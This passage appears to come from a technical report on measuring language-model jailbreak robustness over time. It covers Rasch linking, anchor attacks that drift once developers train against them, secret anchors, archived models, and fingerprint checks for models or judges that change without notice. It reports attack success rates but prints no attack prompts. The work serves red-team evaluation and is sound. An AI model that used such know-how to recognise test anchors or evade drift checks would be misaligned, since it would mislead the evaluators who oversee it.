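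Drift shows up when some attacks change in strength more than others between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a persuasion attack, sent once with no feedback, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, a difference of about three logits. An adaptive search succeeded between 5.0% and 8.8% of the time against every model in the study, a difference of at most 0.6 logits between any two. Both conversions are approximate because the rates are averages. An anchor set of persuasion prompts would therefore have made the newer model look far less robust than an anchor set based on search would. The example also shows that developers' changes can strengthen old attacks as well as weaken them.

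Comparing two versions of the same item can help distinguish a patch from general improvement. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) pairs each published exam question with a paraphrase to find questions that models have memorised. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the question does better on the original.

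For jailbreaks, a paraphrase may be stronger or weaker than the original to begin with, so the tester also needs an older model that was trained before the attack appeared. Suppose the two models resist the two versions at these rates:

| | Original prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 60% |
| New model | 95% | 80% |

The new model's log-odds of resisting the original prompt are 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55 higher than its log-odds of resisting the paraphrase. For the old model, the same difference is 0 − 0.41 = −0.41. The difference rose by 1.96, so the original prompt has lost about two logits of effectiveness beyond any general improvement. Under the Rasch model, the robustness of both models and the difficulty of both prompts cancel out of this calculation.

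The check detects only training on the particular wording. If the developer trained against the whole technique, the paraphrase will also be weaker, and the difference will be close to zero.

### Secret anchors, robust links and archived models

Keeping anchors secret is the most direct protection. MLCommons describes its attacks in general terms but withholds the details that would let others reproduce them or train against them. Secrecy is hard to maintain, however, because a provider can see every prompt that reaches its model and may use the suspicious ones to improve its filters. Defences developed against similar public attacks can also work against the secret ones. And if only one organisation holds the anchors, others cannot check the link or use it for their own suites.

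Some anchors will drift, and robust linking limits their influence. In the example above, the median difference is 0.5, the correct value. The linking method of Jewsbury and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar effect.

The median works only while patched anchors are a minority, so it would fail in the earlier example, where the developer trained on 60 of 100 templates. If developers had also made the second anchor two logits weaker, the differences would be 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The median would then be 2.5, which is two logits too high and further off than the ordinary average of 1.83.

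Archived models avoid this problem because their saved weights don't change. The tester calibrates newly written attacks on the archived models, as Wang and colleagues did with their panel, and then runs only those attacks on the new models, so it doesn't matter whether developers have trained the new models against the old attacks.

Archived models have the same weakness that appeared with Falcon. If the old models have a robustness of about 0 and the new attacks a difficulty of about 4, the old models will resist them less than 2% of the time, and small judging errors will distort the estimates. The archive therefore needs models at every level of robustness, including recent ones, so that no link relies on models and attacks that are far apart on the scale. The new attacks must also be unfamiliar to the new models, so testers have to write them after those models finish training or keep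 them secret until the test.

Archived models seem the best main link for a scale that has to last, with a small set of secret anchors as a check. Robust linking takes little effort and is worth using on those anchors, but it can't make a public suite reliable once developers have trained against it.

### Models and judges that change without notice

A shared model is useful only if it stays the same, and a provider may change a closed model without changing its name. MLCommons plans to apply its exclusion rule by checkpoint, meaning the exact saved weights, because providers' model names aren't reliable enough.

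Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two checks that an outsider can run. One, the ability-shift check, estimates a model's θ from 40 calibrated items and compares it with the earlier value. It flags differences larger than 40 items could produce by chance. To test it, they instructed models to behave as cautiously as possible on every HarmBench item. This raised θ by a median of 1.69 logits, and the check flagged 84% of these runs.

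The check also distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models, though it could look for differences across eight benchmarks. It is less sensitive to small changes. With 40 well-matched Rasch items, the standard error of θ is about 0.32 logits, so a shift of half a logit would often go unnoticed. If one of five shared models shifted by that much, the link would be off by 0.1 logits.

The response-fingerprint check compares verdicts item by item, so it can tell two models apart even if their scores are the same. In the 41 pairs that the ability check couldn't separate, the two models disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer their models) on 500 items each. By matching these against saved responses, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two further catalogue entries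 agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself on a repeat run, so they probably served the same weights.

The fingerprint needs a baseline because a model's responses vary between runs. On the benchmark Do-Not-Answer, a typical endpoint's verdicts differed from its earlier ones on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the judge measures text similarity and small changes can flip the verdict, the figure was 25%. Even so, one endpoint's behaviour had clearly changed under the same name. Its TruthfulQA verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% when the researchers resampled it.

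These checks show whether a model's behaviour has changed, not whether its weights have, and nobody has tested them against a provider that tries to evade them. For jailbreak work, the fingerprint should include attack items, because a provider could add a filter that blocks jailbreaks without changing any answers to factual questions.

Judges can change in the same way. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. A jailbreak tester could save a few hundred labelled responses to use as this set. Because the responses stay the same, any change in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual randomness must come from the judge. If those verdicts hold steady while the attack success rate against a model changes, the tester can look for the cause in the model.

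### How many shared models a link needs

Researchers have to use shared models to check whether the scale's unit has changed, as well as to find its zero. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) examined this in an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, plotting shared systems' scores on a new version of a test against their scores on the old one. A slope of 1 means the new version only shifts the scores, as a Rasch link assumes. Any other slope means it also stretches or compresses them.

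The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. A comparison of versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this measure, using seven systems and a logarithmic scale, found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If a jailbreak link had that slope but the tester assumed a slope of 1, the estimate for a model three logits above the shared models' average would be off by about 0.6 logits.

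The other comparison, between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, used six systems tested on both. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale but 1.31 in raw percentages, so whether the unit seems to change depends on the scale. Even the logit result is weak evidence of a stable unit, because its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

Both comparisons included so few systems that a departure from 1 had to be about 25% for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. By the earlier calculation, five shared models may be enough to estimate a shift, but they are far too few to confirm that the link requires only a shift.

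A tester needs fewer models if they differ widely in robustness. The standard error of the slope is roughly proportional to 1/(spread × √n), where n is the number of models, so doubling the spread in robustness reduces the number needed to about a quarter.

### Linking whole benchmarks

Sometimes a tester has only published success rates and no results for single attacks. It is still possible to treat each benchmark as one large item and fit a curve to its overall scores, as Ho and colleagues did with their 38 capability benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* applies the idea to 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, using scores that developers reported themselves. Only 10.3% of the possible combinations had a score. Each benchmark gets a curve

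expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same shape as the logistic function. The fitting program alternates between estimating the curves and estimating each model's θ.

To test the resulting scale, the researchers left out whole families of related benchmarks and checked how well θ predicted how models ranked on them. For one group of models, the average rank correlation was 0.84 using all the other benchmarks and 0.80 using only a selected set of ten. For a broader group, the figures were 0.80 and 0.77. The extra benchmarks therefore improved the predictions, even though the data had many gaps.

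The curves added less. A simpler method that fits a straight line to each benchmark reached 0.85 and 0.82 with all the benchmarks, and a plain average of standardised scores reached 0.83 and 0.77. These figures describe only rankings. Curves should matter more for estimating the distances between models when scores are close to 0% or 100%, as they are on many safety benchmarks.

Overlapping benchmarks cause another problem, because questions that appear in several of them count several times. *Balance of Benchmarks* gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Listing some benchmarks repeatedly moved models by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with this weighting and 1.95 without it. Jailbreak suites overlap a good deal. When Wang and colleagues pooled three published sets of harmful requests with 30 of their own, they found 183 near-duplicates among 1,063 requests.

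Linking jailbreak suites by their overall success rates can combine old reports whose raw results are lost, provided that their judges and numbers of attempts were comparable. But it can't distinguish patched attacks from greater robustness. If developers train a model against half the prompts in a suite, the suite's overall success rate falls, and the fitted curve gives the model a higher robustness estimate.
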